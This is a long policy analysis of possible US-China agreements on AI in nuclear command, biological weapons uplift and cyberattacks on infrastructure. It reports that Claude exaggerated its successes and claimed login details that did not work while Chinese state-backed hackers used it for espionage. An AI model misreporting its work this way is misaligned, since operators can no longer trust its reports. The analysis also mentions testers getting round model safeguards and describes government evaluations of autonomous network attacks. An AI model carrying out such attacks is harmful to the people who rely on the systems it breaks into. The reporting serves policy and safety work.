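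American and Chinese experts each compiled their own glossary so that each side could see exactly what the other meant, as Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains. At a meeting in Munich they compared their first six terms, including "autonomy" and "lethality", without seeking shared definitions, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. They had no agreed glossary by October 2025. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reports that the Chinese side had begun to define "meaningful human control", a phrase missing from the American terms.

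Official documents differ in a similar way. US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and that senior officials review certain weapons before formal development and again before fielding. China's position papers, as Qi summarises them, call on major powers to keep military AI safe, reliable and under human control, and favour making rules through the United Nations. The Chinese standard sounds stricter than the flexible American one, but the papers, as Qi describes them, do not specify who must approve a weapon or when.

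Engineers distinguish three levels of human involvement. With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to approve. With a human "on the loop", it acts unless a person stops it. With a human "out of the loop", nobody supervises it in the moment. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper from the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Sisson proposes ways to rank the risks of military AI, and Sun replies that nuclear command needs a human in or on the loop. With a human only on the loop, however, a launch sequence could begin by itself and continue because an officer hesitated. Sun also warns that the human role in many such systems amounts to "formal approval or symbolic oversight". A useful definition of human control would therefore have to say how much time and information the person needs in order to refuse.

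"Major" is no easier to define. A single drone strike on a radar station in the Taiwan Strait could start a war, while an exchange of hundreds of drones elsewhere might not. Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under Biden, avoids the word in his reply to Sisson. He suggests a pledge that any use of weapons in peacetime encounters between the two armed forces, such as when fighters intercept a patrol aircraft, would need a person's explicit approval.

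That is probably the most practical version for conventional forces, because it leaves out wartime combat, where both sides worry most about speed. CNAS (2021) noted that Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity" and Americans of "hyperwar", both meaning combat too fast for people to follow. Compliance would still be hard to check, because if a drone fired, the other side would see the shot but not who had approved it, and would have to rely on the drone's owner for records.

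### Warning and decision support

Extending the pledge to warning and decision support would cover the steps where AI is most likely to mislead a leader. The United States has some domestic basis for this. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision on nuclear use. Congress took a narrower position in the defence authorisation act for 2025, stating as policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision.

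The John Quincy Adams Society (2025), an American foreign policy group, published a paper arguing that Congress should outlaw fully autonomous nuclear weapons systems, but that a ban would not be enough without AI safety research and confidence-building measures with China. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two broader bills in June 2026, one on human responsibility in defence systems and one on readiness for AI. According to Frudd, they would protect human skills as well as human judgment, but neither had passed by late November. Protecting skills makes sense because an officer who has never assessed a warning without software is poorly prepared to overrule the software.

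Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command "unrealistic" and thinks both sides should also consider AI's benefits. Software that spots a faulty sensor could prevent a false alarm. Sun would instead have experts break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into separate steps, identify the risk at each and look for red lines that both governments could accept. One such line might be that AI output alone never counts as confirmation of an attack. Officers would always need evidence from a second, independent kind of sensor, such as radar if the first alarm came from satellites.

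China may also want something different from the talks. Qi's main strategic worry is that AI-assisted reconnaissance will let the stronger side find and destroy the weaker side's nuclear forces, forcing the weaker side to choose between using its weapons and losing them. A rule on how leaders receive warnings would not ease that fear. Among other remedies, he suggests that each side promise not to use nuclear weapons first, which China has long wanted and the United States has long refused. Talks about warning software could therefore quickly turn into talks about nuclear doctrine.

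Compliance would be close to impossible to check with today's methods. Military AI is hard to tell from civilian AI, and Kahl adds that even among military systems, an observer can hardly tell which contain AI. No government would admit inspectors to its nuclear command to find out. Kahl proposes instead that the two sides exchange their principles for testing military AI and written accounts of their procedures, without sharing any code. This would show whether the other side had a serious process, but not whether officers followed it.

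*Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, addresses the common worry that AI changes too fast for such rules. It argues that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology, so an agreement made now would stay relevant for some time. That seems right for nuclear command, where a failure could be catastrophic and officials have good reason to be cautious. The argument is less convincing for the analysis tools that staff use to prepare advice, because an office can adopt them within weeks.

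### Keeping hackers out of nuclear command

Kahl also proposes that the two governments supplement the Lima pledge with one not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command, control and communications. This would help greatly in a crisis, when a government that suddenly lost contact with its missile forces might think an attack had begun. Limiting the pledge to AI makes little sense, however, because the effect on the victim would be the same whether or not AI had written the attack code. A ban on all cyber operations against these systems would be clearer.

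The boundary would be hard to draw because, as Sun points out, the same bombers, missiles and satellite links often serve both nuclear and conventional missions. An army that jammed a satellite to win a conventional battle might also cut off nuclear forces. Spies would object too, because the access they need to read a network is often the same access they would need to disable it. Each government would have to restrain its own intelligence services, which work in secret in this field.

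This extension differs from the others in one helpful way. The victim can search its own networks for intruders without asking permission to visit the other country. It may still blame the wrong culprit, and a third country might want it to. (Limits on cyberattacks against civilian infrastructure raise the same problem on a larger scale.)

A smaller version would protect only the channels the two governments use in a crisis. Kahl suggests that both governments promise never to use AI to fake or manipulate official communications, and that they agree on ways to confirm that a voice or text message is genuine. Officials could check this each time they use the line. Neither side would have to give up anything it is likely to want, and officials could settle it before defining human control.

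### Bringing in the other nuclear powers

Britain and France need little persuading. *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (Saltini and Pan, 2024) reports that the Lima sentence echoed a joint document on human control that the two countries and the United States had already submitted to the review process of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Russia would be the most important addition, since it and the United States have by far the largest arsenals. Sun proposes approaching Britain, France and Russia first and then taking the principle to the United Nations.

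A wider pledge would also matter outside the great powers. In May 2025, Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistan during a short conflict that Perry World House treats as a rare case of conventional fighting between nuclear powers. Missiles between neighbours can arrive within minutes, which makes automated warning more appealing.

The NPT's 2026 review conference, the usual forum, ended without an agreed document, even after its chair cut the draft back to the treaty's most basic principles. The new three-power dialogue announced in Shenzhen includes Russia but leaves out Britain and France. According to ECFR, those two countries have been reluctant to join arms control talks outside the existing process among the five permanent members of the Security Council, and China has used that process to press for a joint promise of no first use. A single sentence on human control would be a much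 smaller request than no first use, and in January 2022 the five agreed on a joint statement that a nuclear war must never be fought.

Adding more countries to the pledge would not make it any easier to verify. Each government would still be vouching for itself, and some of them reveal even less about their nuclear forces than China does.

### Is the pledge too cheap to matter?

Critics can fairly object that Biden and Xi gave up nothing in Lima because neither meant to let a machine launch nuclear weapons. Perry World House accepts much of this, noting that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow an algorithm that launches on its own, although they have made no formal commitment to renounce one. According to CNAS, both countries' nuclear systems already required a human decision in 2022, before any pledge. Keeping the Lima pledge therefore shows little about whether the two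 governments would keep one that stopped them from doing something they wanted to do.

Defenders reply that the pledge sets a baseline. In the joint paper with Sisson, Xiao Qian, also of Tsinghua, calls it a valuable precedent because it showed that national security need not prevent agreement on a question of survival. The 2022 article gives a more practical reason. Its author found in conversations with retired Chinese military leaders that neither side trusted the other to keep humans in control. A government that suspects its rival of automating has a motive to speed up its own programme, and even an unverified pledge can reduce that suspicion a little.

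The better argument for a baseline is that the temptation to automate may grow. Perimeter shows that a nuclear power can want partial automation when it fears losing its leaders in a first strike. Qi describes similar pressure on the weaker side today, and Yuan (2026) covers autonomous nuclear weapons systems in a review of Chinese interest in military AI. Interest is far from a decision to build. But if American sensors became good enough to threaten China's launchers, some planners in Beijing might see automatic retaliation as insurance, and a promise made beforehand would give their opponents inside the government something to cite.

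The Lima sentence is still too vague for that purpose. A government could give an officer thirty seconds to approve a machine's recommendation, with no independent way to judge it, and still claim that a human had made the decision.

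## Is the risk of AI-enabled biological weapons common ground?

The Lima pledge concerns what two governments do with their own weapons, while most proposals on AI and biology concern a third party, such as a terrorist group that uses an AI model to make a pathogen. Neither Washington nor Beijing has any reason to want such a group to succeed. An outbreak that began in one country would soon reach the other on passenger flights. Both governments have also renounced biological weapons by treaty, so neither would have to give up anything it acknowledges having.

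AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports that in May 2026 Scott Bessent said the two sides would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" away from the most powerful models. Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit* reports that in September, after twelve hours of talks with He Lifeng, Bessent wanted shared protocols on uncontrollable agents and on the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Neither government mentioned biology in the text it published that week.

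Unofficial (Track II) talks have gone further. In February 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in Washington and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA) in Beijing, which run a biosecurity dialogue together, published their *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation*. They called for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology, which they said no country could do alone. According to NTI, CACDA's secretary general, Dai Huaicheng, signed for the Chinese side. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has worked on the same danger, and Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* lists a 2026 report on non-state actors among the dialogue's few concrete results.

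This common ground is narrower than it looks, because the joint statements deal mainly with malicious non-state actors. American experts who met in March 2026 at a workshop of the Center for Global Security Research, part of the Lawrence Livermore nuclear weapons laboratory, also considered state weapons programmes and accidental releases. All three dangers remain, according to the center's *Biosecurity 2026* (2026), and the experts were less sure about them than two years earlier. Governments have found state programmes and accidental releases much harder to discuss, largely because of what happened to the treaty.

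### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids its members to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons. Nearly every country belongs to it, including the United States and, since 1984, China. Members may keep and work with dangerous organisms in types and quantities that a peaceful purpose, such as making vaccines, can justify, so a lawful programme and a banned one may use the same organisms and equipment. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia can each veto any action.

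The Soviet Union helped to draft the Convention and broke it almost immediately. In the early 1970s its leaders expanded their weapons programme behind a nominally civilian pharmaceutical organisation, Biopreparat, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it. Western governments had no detailed inside account until a senior Biopreparat scientist defected to Britain in 1989, fourteen years after the Convention took effect. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992 and agreed to visits by American and British experts, but Russia never opened its military laboratories to them.

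Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States rejected it in 2001, arguing that it would fail to catch cheats while exposing defence work and company secrets. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between transparency and security. *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025) reports that some specialists have since concluded that true verification may be impossible. China has long called for a binding protocol with verification, a position that commits it to little while Washington refuses one.

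Trump surprised almost everyone in September 2025 when he told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone ...". He gave no details. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a blog post by someone who has attended Convention meetings for 29 years, records that the White House published no plan and that the United States sent no working paper to the talks in Geneva that December.

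Washington did send Thomas DiNanno, the under secretary of state for arms control, to a lunchtime event there. The American flyer, UNODA's *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), advertised the event as partly about verification. DiNanno suggested that AI could help governments complete their voluntary reports, flag worrying research, detect outbreaks early and screen orders for synthetic DNA. He discussed verification only at the end and did not connect it with AI.

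Fluegel thinks diplomats should treat the speech as a political opening and worry less about its technical content, since a president who wants to export American AI might pay for tools that poorer countries need. Russia, often an obstacle in these talks, called the idea "brilliant". *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, in Georgetown Security Studies Review, is more sceptical. It argues that AI cannot create a verification regime the members have not agreed to, though it could help them compare the information they already share. That seems right, because software can sort the reports that governments submit, but a government with a secret programme would leave it out of its reports.

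The Convention's members have been negotiating a package of improvements since 2022 in a working group that decides by consensus. The fullest account of its August 2026 session, CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), reports that delegates had agreed 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end, some of it only informally. The draft would set up another group to discuss possible verification measures, and the United States was still questioning whether these could be "legally binding". Russia and Iran had objected to other parts in recent sessions. An Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference warned that the whole process "risks imploding" without agreement.

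The last session runs from 7 to 11 December, and the annual meeting of members, from 14 to 16 December, overlaps with the summit in Miami. Even complete success would leave the Convention without inspectors for years. An agreement against non-state misuse is attractive partly because it could go ahead without inspectors.

### Does AI help people make biological weapons?

The two governments have little to agree on if AI adds nothing to what a determined person can already find on the internet. Researchers call what AI adds "uplift", and the best public measurement of it comes from a trial in a real laboratory.

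In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group could use the internet. The other could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone, without instructions, on five tasks that together model how a scientist builds a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

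| Result | Language models and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (main endpoint) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The two groups differed by one person on the main endpoint. The models helped most with growing cells, where the group using them succeeded about six days sooner. They did worse when participants needed exact genetic sequences and the right materials, and often gave wrong answers. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single language model, perhaps because people learn to handle cells by watching someone do it.

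The trial cannot rule out a real effect. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. So few did that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled results from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI made success less likely) to 2.62. People with AI also got further through the steps of nearly every task, even when they did not finish.

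The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the study and had a representative on its advisory board, though the funders had no authority over its design. The study's age is a more serious limit, since the models date from mid-2025, and the researchers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

Developers' more recent assessments are less reassuring, although the companies are judging their own products. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Uplift for well-resourced actors is consistent with the trial, because a trained biologist can tell when a model is wrong and ask a better question, which most novices cannot do. There seems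 to be no comparable public trial of 2026 models.

A small team with some scientific training and money may be more likely to benefit from AI than the lone novice who dominates public discussion. If so, an agreement would need a different target. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* also singles out specialised biological design tools as high-risk. Many of these tools come from university laboratories, which rules for chatbot companies would not cover.

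Chinese companies publish many open-weight models, which anyone can run without the filters a company would place around its own service. The condition Hong and colleagues created by switching off the classifiers is therefore the normal one for such models. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, reported that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common method of getting round its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models it tested. These figures measure how often the models refuse, not how much their answers would help anyone. Chinese officials can also point out that the Commerce Department promotes American AI.

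They would find it harder to dismiss their own researchers. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of Chinese and American models and wrote that it could not rule out that most had passed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks, though firmer conclusions would need closer study. Developers have since replaced the models in both sets of tests, so neither result describes current models. Still, testers in both countries were worried about the same thing before any government had asked them to compare findings.

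### What the two governments have put on paper

The United States addresses biological risks from AI mainly through its purchasing and testing rules. In the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens. It proposed that institutions with federal research money buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. It also proposed that suppliers share information about suspicious customers and that CAISI test frontier models for biological risks. The same plan encouraged open-weight AI and called for countering Chinese influence in international bodies, neither of which makes a joint rule easier.

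China's closest equivalent is the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee released in September 2025. The committee warned that extremists and terrorists could use AI to acquire knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. That matters because a Chinese standards body had removed a similar warning from a draft the year before, Siddiqui and colleagues found. But the framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty under it.

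China has firmer rules for laboratories. Its Biosecurity Law, in force since 2021, bans biological weapons, sorts biotechnology research by risk, and requires buyers of listed equipment and biological agents to register so that the authorities can trace them. The law gives Beijing a legal basis for joining an arrangement on customer checks without new AI legislation.

Chinese public statements about cooperation are vaguer than Bessent's. In June 2026 a commentator in the state newspaper China Daily listed model safety testing and attacks by non-state actors among the subjects the two countries could work on together, but the list did not include biology. But Beijing has not publicly rejected Bessent's proposal.

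### What an agreement could contain

**Screening of DNA orders.** Scientists who need custom-made DNA usually order it from specialist companies. Many of these companies already voluntarily compare orders with a list of dangerous organisms and check that customers are who they claim to be and have a legitimate reason to buy. A joint agreement would set the same minimum screening standard in both countries, so that a buyer turned away by a supplier in one country could not simply order from a supplier in the other.

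Screening orders for synthetic DNA is the most promising of the measures because a buyer still needs the material, whatever advice an AI model has given. Neither country would give up any military advantage, and checking would not require access to a laboratory. With the companies' general consent, each government could place harmless test orders in the other country and see whether the companies questioned them. The American rule depends on federal research money and so does not bind private buyers, a gap Beijing could reasonably ask Washington to close.

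Sharing information about suspicious customers would be harder. Some of those customers would be innocent researchers, and both governments have tightened their controls on sending biological data to each other. Suppliers could begin by agreeing on what counts as suspicious, without exchanging names.

Evaluators estimate how dangerous a model is partly by asking it difficult questions about laboratory work. They keep the most sensitive questions private because published ones end up in training data and a good set can show a malicious reader what matters. Evaluators would therefore keep a shared set on secure computers that only a few named people from each country could use, and they would exchange scores without publishing the questions.

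Many biosecurity experts would object that even this teaches too much. The questions would tell a foreign government which steps its rival considers hardest, and neither country can be sure that the other's evaluators keep their distance from the armed forces. Bucknall and colleagues had similar worries about tests that draw out a model's best performance. A more cautious version avoids most of the problem. Each side would write its own questions and exchange only the broad topics, the scoring method and the score at which a developer must act. (Exchanging evaluations of AI in general raises further difficulties, which come up again with loss of control.)

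The two countries could also repeat Hong and colleagues' trial. Its tasks use a harmless virus and its method is public, so a Chinese university could run it with Chinese models while an American one ran it with newer American models. The results would be more useful to governments than scores on biology tests, because the original trial found that models gave much less practical help than their high scores had led people to expect. However, the trial would be expensive and take eight weeks of laboratory work, and its results would be out of date soon after they are published.

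**Safeguards before a developer publishes weights.** Pacific Forum (2026), a foreign policy institute in Hawaii, argues that the United States and China both have an interest in managing the biological risks of open-source models as these become more capable. In practice, a developer would test how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon before publishing it, including after attempts to remove its safeguards. If the help exceeded an agreed level, the developer would remove the dangerous knowledge from the model, or keep the weights private and offer the model only as a supervised service.

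Anyone can download a published model and test it, which makes compliance unusually easy to check. But published weights cannot be recalled, so the tests would have to happen before release, inside the company, where foreign governments cannot see them. Restricting open-weight releases would also hurt Chinese companies more, because they rely more on these releases to win users abroad, and Beijing could easily see an American proposal to do so as a trap. Bessent added to that risk in May when he told CNBC that the United States would "put in US best practices, US values" and then roll them out to the world.

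**Joint outbreak exercises.** In a tabletop exercise, officials work through an invented emergency, such as an unexplained illness in two port cities. They find out which office to call, what samples and data each country would share, and what each would tell the public. NTI and CACDA recommend joint training and exchanges for younger specialists, which would be a modest start. Exercises reveal little secret information and need no verification. They have become more useful since the United States left the World Health Organization in January 2026, because the two governments now have fewer routine contacts through which to learn of an outbreak.

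### The Tianjin guidelines

Chinese and American institutions have already worked together on biosecurity. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, developed the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines for Codes of Conduct for Scientists with scientists from many countries. The guidelines came out in 2021. China had earlier proposed a code of conduct to members of the Biological Weapons Convention. The guidelines contain ten principles that universities and laboratories can adapt, including principles on ethics, training, publication and the handling of research that someone could misuse.

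The project succeeded during some of the worst months of the argument over COVID-19, which suggests that scientists can cooperate when their governments cannot. But the guidelines are voluntary and concern the conduct of individual researchers, so they required very little of either state.

Even that has become contentious. When delegates in Geneva reached the sentence about the guidelines in August 2026, the United States proposed deleting it, according to CBW Events. Iran wanted members only to "take note" of the guidelines. China answered that an earlier draft had said "endorse" and that it would accept nothing weaker than "acknowledge". The content of the guidelines does not easily explain the American objection, since an American university helped write them. The objection also came weeks before Bessent spoke of shared protocols on biological weapons. Trade officials and arms control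 diplomats may have been following different instructions, but Beijing has reason to ask which of them represent American policy.

### COVID-19 and the accusations about laboratories

The origin of COVID-19 is the most obvious obstacle. In April 2025 the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak in Wuhan as the virus's true origin. Later that month the Chinese government rejected the claim in a white paper and suggested the virus might have appeared earlier in the United States. In June the World Health Organization's scientific advisers said that the question remained open and that China had not supplied the data they had asked for. The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump returned to the subject in the speech that proposed AI verification, blaming the pandemic on "reckless experiments overseas", a remark unlikely to encourage China to help.

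Each government also suspects the other's laboratories. The State Department has reported for years that it cannot establish whether China fully dismantled an earlier biological weapons programme, and that some Chinese research raises concerns under the Convention. Chinese officials have demanded an investigation of Fort Detrick, the US Army's biological research centre in Maryland. In November 2022 only China voted with Russia in the Security Council for an inquiry into American-supported laboratories in Ukraine. Russia is still pressing the Convention's members to report on military laboratories abroad, a proposal aimed largely at the United States.

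Supporters of cooperation reply that the two sides don't need to settle any of this to keep terrorists from obtaining dangerous DNA. In 2004 both voted for Security Council Resolution 1540, which obliges every state to stop non-state actors from acquiring biological weapons, and neither had to accept the other's account of its own programme. The reply is convincing for DNA screening, because companies check the orders and no official has to admit anything about a government laboratory.

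The argument is less convincing for outbreak exercises, although they look like the least contentious of the four measures. Participants would eventually have to ask where the imaginary virus came from and who may inspect the nearest laboratory. The organisers could leave those questions out at first and practise only warnings, samples and treatment, which would still be worth doing. But in a real outbreak, both governments would ask about the laboratory on the first day.

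## Could the two countries limit AI-enabled cyberattacks on critical infrastructure?

The United States and China both openly maintain military cyber forces, whereas neither admits to having biological weapons. An agreement on AI-enabled cyberattacks would have to either restrain the two governments themselves or cover only attacks by others.

American officials wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks in September. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites a Nikkei report that the subject topped the American list for Xi's visit, while Beijing wanted to reopen the question of chips. According to Reuters, American officials also wanted AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that could stop such attacks from spreading. The texts that followed did not include cyberattacks.

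People who call for limits in this area may have any of three agreements in mind.

| Agreement | What it would forbid or require | What it would still permit |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure pledge | Neither government uses AI to disrupt the other's civilian power, water, hospitals and so on | Spying, attacks on military networks and, unless the text says otherwise, intrusions that could serve a later attack |
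| Non-state agreement | Each government acts against criminals and other private users of AI for cyberattacks | Everything the two governments' own hackers do |
| Human-decision rule | Neither government lets an AI agent run an offensive operation that no person has approved | Any attack that a person has approved, including one on a power grid |

The infrastructure pledge is the most ambitious, and its boundary is the least certain. Neither government would sign an agreement to stop spying on the other. Copying a power company's files disrupts nothing, but the same access can be used for sabotage, as it can in nuclear command, and an intruder may keep it for years before anyone decides how to use it. A pledge that banned only the damage would let each side prepare attacks in advance, while one that also banned the preparation would rule out a good deal of ordinary spying.

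### What AI can do in a test network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps to take full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| Model | Reported | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
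| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 |

In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the test, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The May results come from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The Decoder reported that Anthropic also gave the stronger version to its partners.

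AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, is more relevant to infrastructure because it focuses on the kind of equipment that runs industrial plants. Mythos Preview failed there in April, though it got stuck on the ordinary office computers before reaching the industrial part. The later version completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

These tests favor the attacker. AISI gives the model a foothold in an undefended network, with no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems on its own. That limit is less reassuring for infrastructure than for a bank, because many small utilities and shops run old equipment that nobody monitors.

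The pace of improvement is harder to measure. AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, in human working time, that a model can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it lowered the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did better than either trend predicted. But only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, so its tests can no longer measure the best models well.

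AISI had announced no newer frontier result on the 32-step attack by late October. The security company Irregular tested OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra on other tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model could consistently find and exploit serious weaknesses in a range of targets but did not succeed against fully hardened ones.

Chinese models are behind in cyber capability, but not by much. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the two strongest open-weight models tested, both Chinese, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Safeguards did little to hinder the testers. TechInformed reported that Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot, finished the 32-step attack once in ten attempts. Moonshot later published the model's weights. The *UK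 AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) still placed it well below the leading American models.

### Attacks that have already used AI, or may have

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it calls GTG-1002 had used the company's Claude model in an espionage campaign against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers got into a small number of the targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people stepped in for only four to six important decisions in each campaign. Claude also exaggerated its successes and sometimes reported obtaining login details that did not work.

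Much of this is based on Anthropic's own claims. The company published few of the technical traces that other security teams would need to check them, and some researchers doubted that the campaign had run with so little human help. China's foreign ministry said that it was not familiar with the case and that China opposes hacking.

GTG-1002 was spying, so an infrastructure pledge would not have covered it. The sabotage in France in October 2026 is much closer to what such a pledge is meant to prevent. On 11 October hackers overrode the temperature controls of refrigerators across the country. French authorities counted 700 targeted sites and at least 15 fires, according to The Straits Times' *France accuses Iran of being behind supermarket refrigerator hacks*. A second wave in November reached more than 100 establishments in several European countries and affected blood banks. French agencies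 blamed a unit of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. KJZZ's *Iran denies it was behind cyber fridge attacks targeting France* (2026) reports that Iran rejected the accusation as baseless and that the hackers had also hit several small hydroelectric plants.

Scott Bessent said of the attacks on French fridges, "That was a Chinese model," at the Heritage Foundation on 12 November, according to The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model*. He called Chinese models dangerous because they lack guardrails. Eight days later, he said on CNBC that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

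Bessent offered no public evidence about the French case. The broader claim is wrong as stated, because GTG-1002 used an American model. His point about guardrails is better supported. Asianet Newsable's *US And China Reportedly Prepare For High-Stakes AI Safety Dialogue* reports that the Taiwanese security firm TeamT5 found that Chinese hackers favour DeepSeek because it is fairly powerful and refuses few requests. TeamT5 also saw hackers trying to use ChatGPT and Claude.

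China responded through state newspapers. *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026), in Global Times, quotes a Chinese professor who questioned the basis of the allegation. *正听丨污蔑中国AI攻击欧洲制冷系统毫无根据* (胡, 2026), a fuller reply in Science and Technology Daily, points out that neither the French investigation nor the warnings from American, German and Swedish agencies mention a Chinese model. It also cites a British official who said the attacks exploited known flaws in old equipment and did not need advanced AI. Security experts had also told Reuters that the October attack looked easy.

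Bessent could still be right about the model, since Iranian hackers can download Chinese models freely and American officials may hold unpublished evidence. But even if the hackers used a Chinese model, that would not show that Beijing had any part in the attack.

### What the two governments say they want

American officials increasingly treat Chinese models themselves as the danger. In a November report, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already widely used across the American economy, often in ways that are hard to track, and that their security can differ in ways ordinary tests may miss. The committee's recommendations include finding out where the models are running and building an American alternative. Bessent has said the remedy is for American laboratories to stay ahead. Trump also has domestic reasons to take cybersecurity seriously. KJZZ reported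 that by the time he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

Beijing's written position is older and addresses governments. Its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security calls on them to oppose cyber activity that damages or steals important data from other countries' critical infrastructure. China's AI safety framework of September 2025 warns that AI can make cyberattacks easier to carry out. 胡 reports that Moonshot removed data on cyber attack and defence from two stages of training its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, and that Tencent removed material on exploiting weaknesses from the training of Hy4 while keeping the model's ability to find and repair them. These are claims in a state newspaper, but outside testers could check some of them.

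The same commentary accuses Washington of a double standard, citing a US Government Accountability Office report in which investigators got past the safeguards of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and used the models to plan attacks on cities and the power system. So each government has some evidence that the other country's models pose a risk.

### The UN norm of 2015

On paper, the two countries have already accepted most of the infrastructure pledge. In July 2015 a group of experts from 20 governments, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on 11 voluntary norms for state behavior in cyberspace. One is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages another country's critical infrastructure or stops it from serving the public. Another is that states should not knowingly let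 others use their territory for unlawful cyber operations.

That December, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. Later UN groups reaffirmed them by consensus twice in 2021 and again in July 2025, when members also agreed to set up a permanent forum on the subject.

The norm has no legal force, and nobody checks compliance. It refers to international law, but governments disagree about which cyber operations that law forbids. Each state also decides for itself which infrastructure is critical. The American list of 16 sectors includes food and agriculture, so it would cover supermarket refrigerators. China's 2021 regulation names energy, water, transport, finance and several other sectors but not food, although it also covers anything whose failure would seriously harm the country.

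### The Obama–Xi deal on commercial theft

Two months after the expert group reported, the United States and China made their own cyber agreement. American companies had complained for years that Chinese hackers stole their designs and negotiating plans. In 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers, and by the summer of 2015 the Obama administration was preparing sanctions. Xi was due in Washington that September, and his security chief flew there first to settle the dispute. On 25 September the two presidents announced that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of trade secrets intended to give its companies a commercial advantage.

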